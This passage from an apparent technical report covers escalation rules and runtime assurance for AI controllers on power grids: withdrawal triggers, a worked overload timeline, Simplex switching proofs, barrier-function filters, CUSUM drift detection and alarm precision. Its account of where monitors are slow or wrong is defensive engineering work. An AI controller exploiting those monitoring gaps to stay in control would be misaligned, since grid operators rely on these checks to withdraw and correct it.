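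A person with authority also needs time to use it. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems and renewing permission to run them, treats reviewer overload as a reason to escalate because "an unreviewed signal is not a monitored signal". If recommendations arrive faster than the operator can check them, the operator's confirmation is a formality, and the rule should withdraw the AI.

Owners must also decide in advance what to do when data are lost. *R-BED* withdraws permission to use a system in high-consequence cases when the evidence for it expires. This rule suits an AI component, because a conventional method can replace it, but it is a poor fit for load shedding, where a broken meter could then cut off power to a city. For line ratings, PJM requires owners who use dynamic ratings to maintain a table of temperature-based ratings as a backup.

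The last two fields are the return condition and the log entry. Dai and colleagues would record the state of the system, the trigger, the action and the reason for it. For an AI component, the entry also includes the versions of the model and the rule, which are easier to record if engineers keep the thresholds in version-controlled configuration files, as Mushkani proposes. PJM's operators log each failure of a dynamic-rating feed along with the interim arrangement, and close the entry only when the dynamic ratings are back in use, so the next shift can see from an open entry that a fallback is still running. The records can also be used later to calibrate the thresholds.

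### Why the AI's confidence is a poor trigger

A model calculates its confidence from the same data and parameters as its answer. If it has the wrong position for a circuit breaker, it can assign high confidence to an answer about a network that doesn't exist. Confidence also tends to be least informative in conditions unlike the training data, which is when the fallback is needed. Dai and colleagues argue that the authority of language models to act in supply chains should depend on monitoring and on people being ready to override them, and "not model confidence alone". They also think a second AI is a weak check on the first, because the two often share data and blind spots.

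Better triggers come from outside the model. These include the age of an answer, the result of the security check, and the difference between predicted and metered flow after an action. Dai and colleagues suggest also counting how often a conventional program has to repair the AI's proposals before anyone can use them, which takes little effort. Since these checks may rely on the same faulty meter as the model, the rule should use a second measurement where one exists.

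A low confidence score can still be a reason to withdraw the AI. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating language-model advice in industrial plants, allows an AI system's authority to narrow during an episode because evidence has degraded, but never to widen because the model claims that it needs to do more. Applied to confidence, this also means that a high score can't keep the AI in use after the security check has rejected its advice.

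### Separate thresholds for entry and exit

A rule with a single threshold can switch back and forth between the AI and its fallback. For example, the override in Mushkani's traffic simulation triggers when the median wait for pedestrians near sensitive sites exceeds 60 seconds. Across the simulation, the median wait was 90.4 seconds without the override and 55.9 seconds with it. The published algorithm applies the original controller's action whenever every monitor is within bounds. Read literally, it could hand control back as soon as the override brought the median wait below 60 seconds, and waits would climb again. Mushkani sets maximum durations for overrides but no minimum durations or separate exit threshold.

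The remedy is to leave a tier at a lower value than the one that triggered it. PJM's load-dump rule does this by requiring operators to bring the flow below the emergency rating, which is 13% lower than the load-dump rating in the training-slide example. PJM also keeps neighbouring entry thresholds apart. If an owner calculates the same value for a facility's short-term and load-dump ratings, it must submit a short-term rating at least 3% below the load-dump rating, so operators have some warning before the most urgent deadline applies.

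A gap between thresholds deals with fluctuating measurements, but it doesn't show that the original problem has gone. Suppose a line has a limit of 1,000 and an exit threshold of 950, and redispatch has lowered its flow from 1,120 to 940. The flow meets the exit threshold, but undoing the redispatch would raise it back to 1,120. The return condition must therefore also require a calculation showing that the flow will stay low after operators reverse the fallback.

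Returning to the AI is a separate decision, because readings from the line cannot show whether someone has repaired the model. *HAIF* recommends at least 3, 5 or 8 work cycles, depending on the level, without a critical error before an AI system moves up a level, while a single critical error moves it down at once. In high-consequence cases, *R-BED* requires someone outside the team that made a fix to verify it. Both are proposals for AI in general, and *HAIF*'s cycle counts are not calibrated for grids. Making it harder to move up than down is still sound for AI advice, provided that the fallback costs little to run for a few days.

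### When to skip a tier

Operators should skip a tier that can't finish in time or that depends on something already out of service. PJM's 2018 draft applies this principle by calling for load shedding 5 minutes before a rating's time limit. The response can also depend on the size of the overload. NYISO's *Emergency Operations Manual* (2019) gives operators 15 minutes to bring a line back to its long-term emergency rating if the flow is below the short-term one. At or above the short-term rating, they must start corrective action immediately, which may include load shedding.

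Skipping the milder measures relies on a forecast of what they can achieve, and if that forecast is too pessimistic, customers would lose power unnecessarily. The forecast should therefore come from a conventional program. An operator who has ruled out the milder measures can also wait until the latest safe moment to shed load, because a stalled plant may recover before then.

The drastic tier must be ready before anyone can skip to it. When power transfers across certain parts of PJM's network reach 95% of their limit, operators prepare redispatch and emergency procedures short of load shedding.

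### An escalation table for one line

In a hypothetical grid, lines A and B carry power from western plants to an eastern city. Line B can carry 1,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA) continuously and has an emergency rating of 1,200 MVA for up to 15 minutes. If line A trips at a busy time, the flow on line B rises to 1,120 MVA, which the N-1 requirement allows because it is within the emergency rating. An AI system recommends a switching action that would move some of the flow to a smaller line, C.

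Moving 100 megawatts of generation from west to east reduces the flow on line B by 50 MVA, and disconnecting 100 megawatts of load in the city reduces it by 60 MVA. Normal redispatch lowers the flow by 20 MVA a minute. The example leaves out the further work of securing the grid against its next loss.

| Field | 1. AI-recommended switching | 2. Conservative redispatch | 3. Automatic generator trip | 4. Ordered load shedding |
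|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and source | Flow on line B, from meters at both ends | Security check, clock and the same meters | Flow on line B, from two dedicated relays | Conventional program's flow forecast; the same meters |
| Threshold | Above 1,000 MVA | One rejected recommendation; none confirmed by minute 3; or flow still above 1,000 a minute after switching | Above 1,200 MVA | At minute 10, a forecast above 1,000 for minute 15; or flow still above 1,200 a minute after tier 3 acts |
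| Persistence time | Three readings, 4 seconds apart | None | 5 seconds | None |
| Action | Move about 150 MVA from line B to line C | Shift generation from west to east, aiming for 950 on line B | Trip a 200 MW western unit, taking 100 MVA off line B | Disconnect city load in 25 MW blocks, aiming for 980 on line B |
| Authority | Operator, after the security check | Operator alone | Automatic, with logic approved in advance | Operator alone |
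| Missing data | Go to tier 2 | Use the last confirmed flow, corrected for later actions | One relay lost: rely on the other. Both lost: limit flow on A and B in advance | Use the last confirmed flow, corrected for later actions; keep the clock running |
| Return condition | Below 950 for 10 minutes, and forecast to stay there once operators reverse the switching | The same test for reversing redispatch; a separate repair test for the AI | Below 950 for 10 minutes, then reconnect the unit on the operator's order | Below 950 for 10 minutes, then one block every 5 minutes if the flow will stay below 950 |
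| Log entry | Model version, recommendation, check result, decision | Reason for leaving the AI, plant instructions | Relay readings, time of trip | Forecast, blocks, times off and on |

The AI has only until minute 3 because redispatch takes half a minute to start and another six minutes to bring 1,120 below 1,000, and it must finish before the decision on load shedding at minute 10. A threshold of one rejected recommendation is strict, which suits an emergency with a 15-minute limit. On a quiet day the owner could tolerate several rejections, since a wrong answer only wastes time if the check catches it.

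Protection has no column because it can act at any moment. The numbered tiers don't always follow in order. If the outage had pushed the flow to 1,230, the automatic scheme would have tripped its generator after 5 seconds and brought the flow to 1,130. The operator would then have gone directly to redispatch, with the 15-minute clock still running.

### One event, minute by minute

| Time (min:s) | Flow on line B (MVA) | What happens |
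|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 1,120 | Lightning trips line A. Flow on line B jumps from 780, and the 15-minute clock starts. |
| 0:12 | 1,120 | The third high reading sets off the alarm. The AI and the conventional redispatch program both start calculating. |
| 0:20 | 1,120 | The conventional program has a plan ready: shift 340 MW from west to east. |
| 0:50 | 1,120 | The AI recommends moving 150 MVA to line C, with 98% confidence. |
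| 1:20 | 1,120 | The security check rejects the switching, because line C would carry 640 against an emergency rating of 600. |
| 1:30 | 1,120 | The operator confirms the redispatch. |
| 2:00 | 1,120 | The plants respond, and the flow begins to fall. |
| 5:00 | 1,060 | The larger of two eastern plants sticks at its current output. The new forecast is 1,025 at best. The operator calls up a gas turbine that needs 20 minutes to start. |
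| 10:00 | 1,035 | The forecast for minute 15 is still 1,025. The operator orders 75 MW of load shedding. |
| 12:00 | 980 | The local utility has disconnected three blocks, and the second eastern plant has reached its target. |
| 25:00 | 980 | The gas turbine starts to supply power. |
| 30:00 | 930 | The turbine reaches 100 MW. |
| 38:00 | 945 | The flow has been below 950 for 10 minutes, so the operator reconnects one block. |
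| 47:00 | 930 | The repaired eastern plant has added 60 MW, and the operator reconnects the second block. |
| 52:00 | 945 | The operator reconnects the last block. |

The AI's 98% confidence made no difference, because the rule depends on the security check. Trying the AI first delayed the redispatch, which the operator could otherwise have confirmed at 0:30. The larger eastern plant would then have had an extra minute to raise its output before it stuck, the flow would have fallen to 1,010 instead of 1,025, and two blocks of load shedding would have been enough. But if the AI's recommendation had been sound, line B would have been at 970 within a few minutes and nobody would have lost power. An owner could avoid most of this trade-off by starting the redispatch at 0:30 in every case and reversing it if the switching works, though this would produce some unneeded generation.

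At minute 5 the operator knew that redispatch would probably fall short, but waited because the stuck plant might recover. Shedding load immediately would have given line B more time to cool, but would have left customers without power for five more minutes. The target of 980 also balances the risk of overload against the amount of load shed. Stopping just below 1,000 would have required shedding only about 42 MW, or two blocks in practice, but a small rise in demand could have overloaded the line again. Aiming for 950 would have required shedding five blocks.

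The first block to return was off for about 26 minutes and the last for about 40. If the last block always serves the same district, the running total kept under a cap on unequal cuts like Mushkani's would show the disparity, and the owner could rotate the order in which blocks return.

By minute 52 every customer has power again, but the AI is still out of use. Its engineers find that it had an old winter rating for line C, which explains why it treated 640 as acceptable. They correct the rating, and a colleague from another team replays the event and confirms that the model no longer recommends the switching. The model then runs in shadow mode, where it receives live data but operators don't see its advice, until it meets the owner's test for return. Line A may have been back in service for days by then.

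## What mathematics can guarantee about switching and alarms

The escalation table for line B gives the AI only until minute 3, so that conventional redispatch still has time to finish. Control engineers have a general version of this rule and can prove that a system following it stays within its limits however bad the AI's commands are. The proof holds only if the fallback works, the grid model is accurate and the measurements are correct. The statistical guarantees for detecting a failing AI by monitoring it are weaker, because monitors are either slow or frequently wrong.

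### The Simplex architecture

The general rule comes from the Simplex architecture, which combines an untrusted controller, a simpler trusted controller and a decision module that switches between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the architecture to about twenty years earlier, and Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, explained the reasoning behind it in a 2001 article. Sha's later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The aircraft's normal controller is complex software that optimises its flight, while its secondary controller uses well-understood control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states that the secondary controller can stabilise, so that the secondary controller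 can always take over.

Sha points out that a command from the complex controller is safe to carry out if the simple controller could handle the resulting state, even if nobody can prove that the command is correct. A grid operator could therefore use an AI's redispatch without knowing whether it is the best one available.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy every limit, from recoverable states, which are admissible states from which the trusted controller can keep the system within those limits from then on. Some admissible states are not recoverable because the trusted controller needs time to act. Foo's slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, on Sha's 2001 article of the same name, compare this to a car that brakes too late to avoid a wall. For example, if the flow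 on line B is 1,190 MVA and rising by 30 MVA a minute, the state is admissible because the flow is below the emergency rating of 1,200 MVA. It is not recoverable, because redispatch takes half a minute to start, by which time the flow will be 1,205 MVA.

The decision module checks the system at regular intervals. Let R be the set of recoverable states and xₖ the state at check k. Let Reach(xₖ) contain every state that the system could pass through before the next check, whatever the AI commands. The switching rule is then:

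The AI may act after check k only if Reach(xₖ) lies entirely inside R. Otherwise the trusted controller acts.

The safety proof is a short induction. Assume that the system starts in R and is still in R at check k. If the rule lets the AI act, every state the system could reach up to the next check is in R, so the system is in R at check k+1. If the rule does not let the AI act, the trusted controller takes over from a recoverable state and, by the definition of R, keeps the system in R. The system therefore always stays in R, and since every state in R is admissible, it never breaks a limit.

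The proof does not depend on how the AI chooses its commands, so engineers can retrain the model without redoing the proof. This could ease the problem that PRC-012-2 poses for learned models, because reviewers could examine the decision module and the trusted controller in detail, then allow new versions of the model as long as these two parts stay the same.

The guarantee rests on five assumptions:

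- The system starts in a recoverable state.
- The trusted controller really can hold the system from every state in R.
- Reach covers everything that can happen before the next check, including faults in the grid.
- The measurements show the true state.
- The decision module and the trusted controller both work, on time, at every check.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses the last of these, because a crash of either component voids the guarantee. Sha adds that a fault in the untrusted software must not be able to corrupt the trusted parts. If an AI and its fallback share a server, they would need strict separation to meet this condition.

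### Finding the recoverable states

For systems that behave almost linearly, engineers can calculate part of R with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that the trusted controller always reduces. The states where this quantity is below a given value form an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional equivalent of an oval. Once the system is inside, the trusted controller keeps it there and brings it back to its target. In the method described in Foo's slides, engineers look for the largest ellipsoid that fits within the operating limits and switch controllers at its edge. Some states outside it may also be recoverable, so this rule will sometimes replace the AI unnecessarily. Chemical plants often have no precise model, according to the slides, so their engineers may have to find the region by experiment.

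Conventional redispatch is harder to treat this way because it solves a new optimisation problem each time, and nobody can verify its output for every state in advance. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to trust a fallback. One is to verify it thoroughly beforehand, which is practical for a fixed response such as the roll and pull-up in an aircraft's automatic ground-collision system. The other is to compute a safe course of action while the system runs and keep the latest one ready. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove that runtime checks can replace advance verification of the fallback.

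A control room could apply this by accepting the AI's switching only after the conventional program had found a complete redispatch plan for the resulting grid. If the program found no plan in time, the operator would carry out the previous plan, which would still be valid. The induction then applies to stored plans, because there is a safe plan at the start and the AI may act only if another will be available after its action.

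A decision module also needs a rule for handing control back to the AI. Mehmood and colleagues switch to the fallback when the distance to the edge of R is less than the most it could shrink in one interval, and return to the AI only when the distance exceeds several times that amount. For example, if the flow on a line can rise by at most 20 MVA between checks, the AI loses control when less than 20 MVA of room remains and regains it when there is more than 100 MVA. The AI can then keep control for at least four more intervals. This gives a mathematical basis for the separate entry and exit thresholds in a good escalation rule.

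Sha's article also gives a reason for investing in a single simple fallback instead of several complex programs that vote. In the model that Foo reproduces, a program works throughout a fixed period with probability e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent developing it. With C = 1 and E = 10, one program works with a probability of about 90%. If the same effort is divided among three programs, each works with a probability of 74%, and the probability that at least two of them work is 83%. With three times the total effort, however, voting is slightly more reliable than a single program (97.5% against 96.7%). But the calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, and AI models trained on the same data probably won't, which weakens the case for voting.

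### Shields and barrier functions

Shielding replaces individual actions and leaves the AI in place. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) applies it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The shield can either give the program a list of safe actions before it chooses, or check its choice afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe.

The method treats safety as a game against the environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if some strategy avoids failure forever, whatever the environment does. Software can find these states by removing the failed states, then repeatedly removing every state from which the environment can force the system into a removed state at the next step, until there are no more to remove. The safe set can be larger than R in Simplex because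 it allows any strategy, not just one chosen fallback.

This calculation needs a finite model of the environment, which is a serious obstacle for grids. Twenty lines that can each be open or closed give more than a million combinations, even without counting demand or generation. An exact shield is therefore realistic for one substation or a small group of lines. Designers of larger systems have to simplify the model or look only a few steps ahead.

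Control barrier functions suit quantities that vary continuously, such as flow and frequency. Ames and colleagues define them in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), with cruise control and lane keeping in cars as examples. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. Every control action must then satisfy

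dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = 0.5h per minute and h is the room left on a line, the flow may rise by 30 MVA a minute when there are 60 MVA of room, but by only 5 when there are 10. At the limit it may not rise at all, so it cannot cross.

A filter based on this condition makes the smallest change to the AI's command that satisfies the inequality. For many systems this is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The AI keeps control, and the filter intervenes more as the system approaches its limit. But the designer has to find an h for which an allowed command always exists. If the flow must stop rising within seconds and the plants need minutes to respond, no command satisfies the inequality. Filters can also chatter, repeatedly switching their corrections on and off. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction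 of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives chattering as one reason to prefer Simplex in systems with little computing power.

### What recent grid designs prove

*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) replaces an absolute guarantee with a bounded error. It presents filters for inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels, wind turbines and batteries to the grid. Each filter corrects its inverter's power output to keep frequency within set limits after a sudden imbalance. The ideal filter provably does this in a simplified grid model, but it needs data from the whole network and a central calculation.

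The practical version uses only the frequency at each inverter and its rate of change. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese calculate a bound on how far its results can differ from the ideal filter's, given the filter's speed, changes in load and errors in the frequency estimate. They also analyse what happens when inverters have little spare power, and test the filters in a detailed simulation of the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard test grid. A designer can use the bound to set a safety margin. If frequency might overshoot a limit by 0.05 hertz, for instance, the designer can set the filter's limit 0.05 hertz inside the real one.

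Similar filters could supervise slower controls. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) proposes one that would correct the commands of automatic generation control, the central software that adjusts plant output, before they overload a line. In a linear model, line flows change in proportion to these commands, so the filter can enforce line limits directly. It is still unknown whether an allowed command always exists when plants and batteries run short of power or energy, or how measurement delays and errors affect filters inside inverters.

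A grid with several AI controllers needs more than a separate safety proof for each, because actions that are safe individually can together overload a shared line. Mehmood and colleagues solve this in their distributed version of Simplex by dividing each shared limit in half. If two areas share a line with 100 MVA of room, each may add up to 50 MVA, and the total stays within the limit without any communication between the controllers. However, the rule also forbids additions of 70 and 10 MVA, which would have fitted. The guarantee holds only if every controller follows the scheme, which would be hard to ensure where neighbouring areas have different owners.

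*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) claims more than its safety check can guarantee. The check simulates each action proposed by a learned policy one step ahead and rejects it if a line would exceed its limit. Malik describes safety under this check as a runtime invariant that doesn't depend on the quality of the policy. But an action can pass the check and still lead to a state from which no later action avoids an overload. In normal conditions on a small test grid, runs with the check lasted 187.6 of 200 steps on average, compared with 164.3 without it. Runs that apparently combined the check with random actions lasted only 102.1, but they would have lasted all 200 if the check guaranteed safety regardless of the policy.

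Shamseldein (2026), in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to set the output of power plants. One program checks the predicted line flows, and another forecasts frequency over the next second. If either rejects a proposal, conventional automatic generation control takes over. Shamseldein concludes that, at worst, the system will perform as well as the industry does now. This follows only if conventional control can recover from the state the AI leaves the grid in, which neither program tests. A one-second forecast can also end before frequency reaches its lowest point, which took about 10 seconds in NERC's example from western North America.

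The frequency forecast also treats the whole grid as a single machine, so it cannot show generators in one region swinging against those in another. Shamseldein acknowledges this limitation and calculates how quickly the main swing would die away. With fewer conventional generators on the grid, the damping ratio was 0.0315 under conventional control but 0.0140 under the AI, the same as with no controller. Shamseldein attributes the lower figure to the linear analysis, which cannot represent the AI's nonlinear behaviour. Even if this is right, nothing in the design shows that the AI damps the swing adequately.

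*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and Smolka, 2022) proves a stronger result for a smaller system. It uses one barrier function both to prove that the trusted controller is safe and to derive the switching conditions. In the experiments, the microgrid stayed safe even during attacks on the neural network controlling it, as the induction argument implies.

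### The time budget

Whether operators can recover from an overload depends on the time left as well as on the flow. A fallback works only if

detection time + decision time + action time ≤ time that the rating allows

Suppose the plants that can relieve line B are slower and less well placed than in the earlier example. Together they shift 20 MW a minute from west to east, and 30% of this comes off the line, so the line's load falls by 6 MW a minute (treating megawatts and megavolt-amperes as equal). Detection and approval take 3 minutes. Clearing a 60 MW overload then takes 3 + 60/6 = 13 minutes, which fits within the 15-minute rating. A 90 MW overload would take 3 + 90/6 = 18 minutes, so the rule must go straight to a faster tier instead of waiting for redispatch to fail.

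The dividing line is 72 MW, the most that redispatch can remove in the remaining 12 minutes. The same calculation gives a simple barrier function. If an overload of x megawatts has τ minutes left on its rating and nobody has yet begun to respond, let

h = 6(τ − 3) − x

For the 60 MW overload at the start, h is 12. It falls by 6 for every minute that operators wait, so the AI has 2 minutes to try its own remedy before redispatch becomes too late. For the 90 MW overload, h is −18, so a faster tier has to remove at least 18 MW. In the earlier example, 60% of any load shed in the city comes off line B, so shedding two blocks of 25 MW would remove 30 MW. Redispatch can remove the rest in time if operators start it at once, so they should use both tiers together.

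All this assumes that every plant responds. Suppose the largest one, which supplies 12 of the 20 MW a minute, fails to respond. Relief drops to 2.4 MW a minute, and redispatch can clear only about 29 MW in 12 minutes. A guarantee that holds even if one plant fails is therefore much weaker. An owner who insisted on it for the 60 MW overload would have to shed about 50 MW of load immediately, which would usually be unnecessary. It seems better to start redispatch immediately and delay load shedding until the latest safe moment.

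### How fast a monitor can detect drift

The time budget deals with a problem in the grid that operators can already see. A drift monitor looks for a gradual decline in the AI, such as a model whose flow predictions get worse as new solar farms open. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard method. Suppose software compares predicted with metered flow every five minutes and divides the error by its usual standard deviation to get a number z. It then updates a running total:

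S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

An alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold. While the model is working normally, z averages zero and S keeps falling back to zero. If the errors shift upwards by one standard deviation, S rises by 0.5 per sample on average. The 0.5 in the formula is half the shift the designer wants to detect.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average time between false alarms is at least e^threshold samples. A year has 105,120 five-minute samples, so a threshold of ln(105,120), or about 11.6, ensures no more than one false alarm a year on average. If the total rises by 0.5 per sample, it reaches that threshold in about 23 samples.

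| False alarms tolerated, at most | Threshold | Average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One a day | 5.7 | 11 samples, or 57 minutes |
| One a month | 9.1 | 18 samples, or 1.5 hours |
| One a year | 11.6 | 23 samples, or nearly 2 hours |

These thresholds are higher than necessary because the exponential formula is a lower bound. A closer approximation gives a threshold of about 9.7 for one false alarm a year and a delay of about 20 samples, or 100 minutes. But real forecast errors raise the threshold needed. If a model underestimates demand at 3 p.m. on a hot day, it will probably do so again at 3:05, and such runs of similar errors increase the total even when the model has not changed.

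CUSUM is still far better than an alarm on single errors. That alarm would need a limit of about 4.3 standard deviations to keep false alarms to one a year, and it would then take nearly a week to detect the same shift. But both are too slow to protect a line with a 15-minute rating. With its threshold set for one false alarm a year, CUSUM takes about five samples, or 25 minutes, to detect even a shift of three standard deviations. Drift monitors therefore cannot replace hard limits on flow, voltage and the age of an answer. They are useful for deciding whether to withdraw a model for repair, where a delay of two hours matters less.

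### How many alarms are right

Other monitors check each recommendation as it arrives. Suppose an AI makes one every five minutes, or 105,120 a year, and 0.1% of them, about 105, are faulty. A monitor that catches 95% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 100 correct alarms and 1,050 false ones a year, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. Operators would get about three alarms a day but only about two correct ones a week, and the monitor would still miss about five faulty recommendations a year.

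Most alarms are false because faults are rare, so catching more faults would barely help. Even if the monitor caught all 105, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would make almost half of them correct. An owner could also require two monitors to agree. If both had the original error rates and their errors were independent, about 90% of joint alarms would be correct, but the pair would miss ten faults a year. Two monitors that read the same meters would do worse.

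An alarm that is right 9% of the time is good enough for switching from the AI to an equally safe conventional calculation, but far too unreliable to trigger load shedding. Operators who had to investigate every alarm might also stop taking them seriously. Dai and colleagues recommend setting thresholds by weighing missed detections, false alarms, delay and the workload of the people who review alarms. The right balance will differ between tiers.

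The share of alarms that are right will also differ between days. If a storm raised the share of faulty recommendations to 5% and the monitor kept the same error rates, 83% of its alarms would be right. But the monitor may become less accurate in a storm. A yearly average of its error rates would mostly reflect quiet days, so the owner should measure them separately in unusual conditions.

### Where the proofs stop

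Engineers calculate recoverable states from a model of the grid, which a physical failure can make inaccurate. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a Simplex design may stop working after such a failure. In the time-budget example, suppose another line trips, so that shifting generation now reduces the load on line B by only 20% of the amount shifted. Relief falls to 4 MW a minute, and the 60 MW overload takes 18 minutes to clear instead of 13. A rule based on the old network would still give the AI 2 minutes to try its own remedy, when the operator should already be preparing to shed load.

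*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends barrier functions to systems whose behaviour departs somewhat from the model. But a line trip is a sudden and often large change, so engineers need to recalculate the recoverable states afterwards or calculate them in advance for each possible outage. Preparing for single outages is feasible, but a grid with 1,000 elements has 499,500 possible pairs of outages.

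The decision module can keep its guarantee despite measurement errors if their maximum size is known. If a meter can be wrong by up to 20 MVA, for example, the module can treat every reading as 20 MVA higher. The error from a wrong breaker position has no known maximum, because the software then calculates flows for a different network. Protection against a compromised AI, such as Damare and colleagues demonstrated, does not cover false measurements that reach the decision module itself. Shamseldein leaves tests with delayed and corrupted measurements to future work, so there is no evidence yet of how that design would perform with either.

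The induction also fails if the trusted controller is unavailable when the decision module switches to it. An AI can cause this without malfunctioning by using up the spare generating capacity that redispatch needs. Designers can prevent this by including reserves in the state that the decision module checks, so that an action that uses too much of them counts as leaving R. A crash of the redispatch program is harder to deal with, because redispatch then can't recover the grid from any state, and the rule would hand control to a program that isn't running. Operators would have to bring the grid into a state that the next tier can handle, assuming the same fault has not disabled that tier too.

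## Simulated grids with AI controllers and fallbacks

Researchers have tried designs like these on simulated grids, where they can count how often the fallback acts. The fallback in Shamseldein's power plant controller acted on from under 1% of decisions to nearly all of them, depending on the model version and grid conditions.

### The Decision Transformer controller

This controller uses a Decision Transformer, a neural network that takes recent grid states and commands together with a target score, and predicts the command that would come next in a run with that score. Shamseldein trained it on 12 simulated hours of conventional automatic generation control, with random noise added for variety. The test grid is a simplified model of the north-eastern United States and neighbouring areas, with 140 substations, 48 generators and 233 lines. To imitate a grid with a lot of wind power, Shamseldein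 cut the inertia of the 14 largest generators to a tenth.

The controller repeats these steps every tenth of a second:

1. It adds the latest measurements to a record of the past 3.2 seconds.
2. The transformer proposes a new output for every plant.
3. A program predicts the resulting flow on each line.
4. If any flow would exceed its limit, the controller discards the proposal and sends the conventional command.
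5. Otherwise, another program simulates the grid's frequency over the next second.
6. If frequency would fall below 59.4 hertz, where automatic load shedding starts, the controller sends the conventional command.
7. If the proposal passes both checks, the controller sends it to the plants.

The prediction in step 3 is:

predicted flow = measured flow + H × (proposed output − previous output)

H lists how many megawatts each line gains for every extra megawatt from each plant. For a change of 300 megawatts, the prediction was within 3.33 megawatts of a full power-flow calculation. Shamseldein recommends a safety margin of about 10 megawatts.

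The main test was 22 runs of 40 seconds each, most with random jumps in demand. The fallback acted on 0.78% of steps. The AI cut the accumulated area control error, a measure of how far an area's generation is from what it should be, by more than 99%. But the error under conventional control was only 0.26 megawatt-seconds per run, an average of about 7 kilowatts, and Shamseldein acknowledges that the percentage could mislead. The simulator forces supply to match demand at every step, so frequency hardly depends on the controller, and both controllers recorded the same minimum of 59.407 hertz. The runs therefore can't show whether the fallback would stop a frequency collapse.

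Other tests gave very different fallback rates. The inertia figures below are the number of seconds the generators' stored energy could supply their full output.

| Test | Share of steps on which the fallback acted |
|---|---|
| Main test | 0.78% |
| Inertia of 3.1 seconds, as in the main test | 1.6% |
| Inertia of 2.1 seconds | 11.5% |
| Inertia of 4.1 seconds | 99.9% |
| Original grid, inertia of 5.2 seconds | 99.9% |
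| Model retrained on all the data | 14% |
| Another retrained model, at various control intervals | 95–100% |

Shamseldein attributes the 99.9% figures to the model having learned on a grid with less inertia. But the paper also reports that the training data covered inertia from 3 to 8 seconds. Both grids with 99.9% fallback are inside that range, while the 2.1-second grid, which needed the fallback far less, is outside it. The cause is therefore unclear, and an owner could not have used the training range to predict where the model would fail.

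When the fallback acts on 95% of steps, any good result comes mostly from conventional control. An escalation rule should then withdraw the model for repair, because retrying it ten times a second achieves little. Owners should also remeasure the fallback rate for each new version, since retraining alone raised it from under 1% to 14% or more.

### Does reverting limit the worst case?

Shamseldein claims that, at least in simulation, reverting to conventional control limits the worst case to today's industry standard. But the algorithm assumes that conventional control can recover from whatever state the AI leaves, and when it rejects an AI proposal, it sends the conventional command without checking it. For example, if a line has a limit of 1,200 megawatts, the algorithm would reject an AI proposal that would load the line to 1,250 but then send a conventional command that would load it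 to 1,260.

The flow check compares the flow on each line with the line's emergency rating, but doesn't track how long the flow stays above the normal rating. An AI that kept a line's flow between its normal and emergency ratings would pass all 9,000 checks in the 15 minutes that PJM allows for correcting such a flow. The check also doesn't cover the loss of another line, so it can accept a command that leaves the grid without N-1 security. The paper's text describes limits on voltage and on how fast frequency may change, but the printed algorithm omits both.

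Line outages would be a good test of the claim, but the simulator could solve the power flow for only 1 of the 20 that Shamseldein tried. Shamseldein attributes the 19 failures to the test grid and the solver, not the controller, but they still leave almost no evidence about how the AI or its fallback would perform after a line outage. The simulator solved the power flow for all 20 generator outages, and the fallback acted on about 1% of steps. The claimed bound is therefore plausible for generator outages in this simulator but untested for most line outages.

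### Competitions in running a grid

The French transmission operator RTE has run competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network since 2019. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys their history. Competitors submit programs, called agents, that control a simulated grid in five-minute steps. Agents can switch lines and rearrange substations almost for free, or change plant output at a cost. A line that stays overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, trips, and its flow shifts to other lines. The run ends as soon as any customers lose power, so agents cannot use the most important option in a real emergency, which is to cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest.

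*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), a review of the 2020 competition, envisions AI that assists operators rather than running the grid autonomously. An assistant has to know when it needs help, so the 2021 competition also required agents to warn an operator before failing. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results. The grid was about a third of the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard test grid. Agents ran it for 24 separate weeks while a simulated opponent disconnected one line for two to eight hours about once a day.

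Each alarm named one of three areas and used one unit of the operator's attention. The agent could save up to three units and regained 1.5 a day, so it could not simply warn all the time. An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, and 35 minutes was ideal. Marot and colleagues reasoned that a later alarm would leave the operator no time to study the problem. The alarm score made up 30% of the total and worked as follows:

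| Outcome of the week | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps the grid running | 100 |
| It fails after a valid alarm for the right area | Up to 100, depending on timing |
| It fails after a valid alarm for the wrong area | About two-thirds of that |
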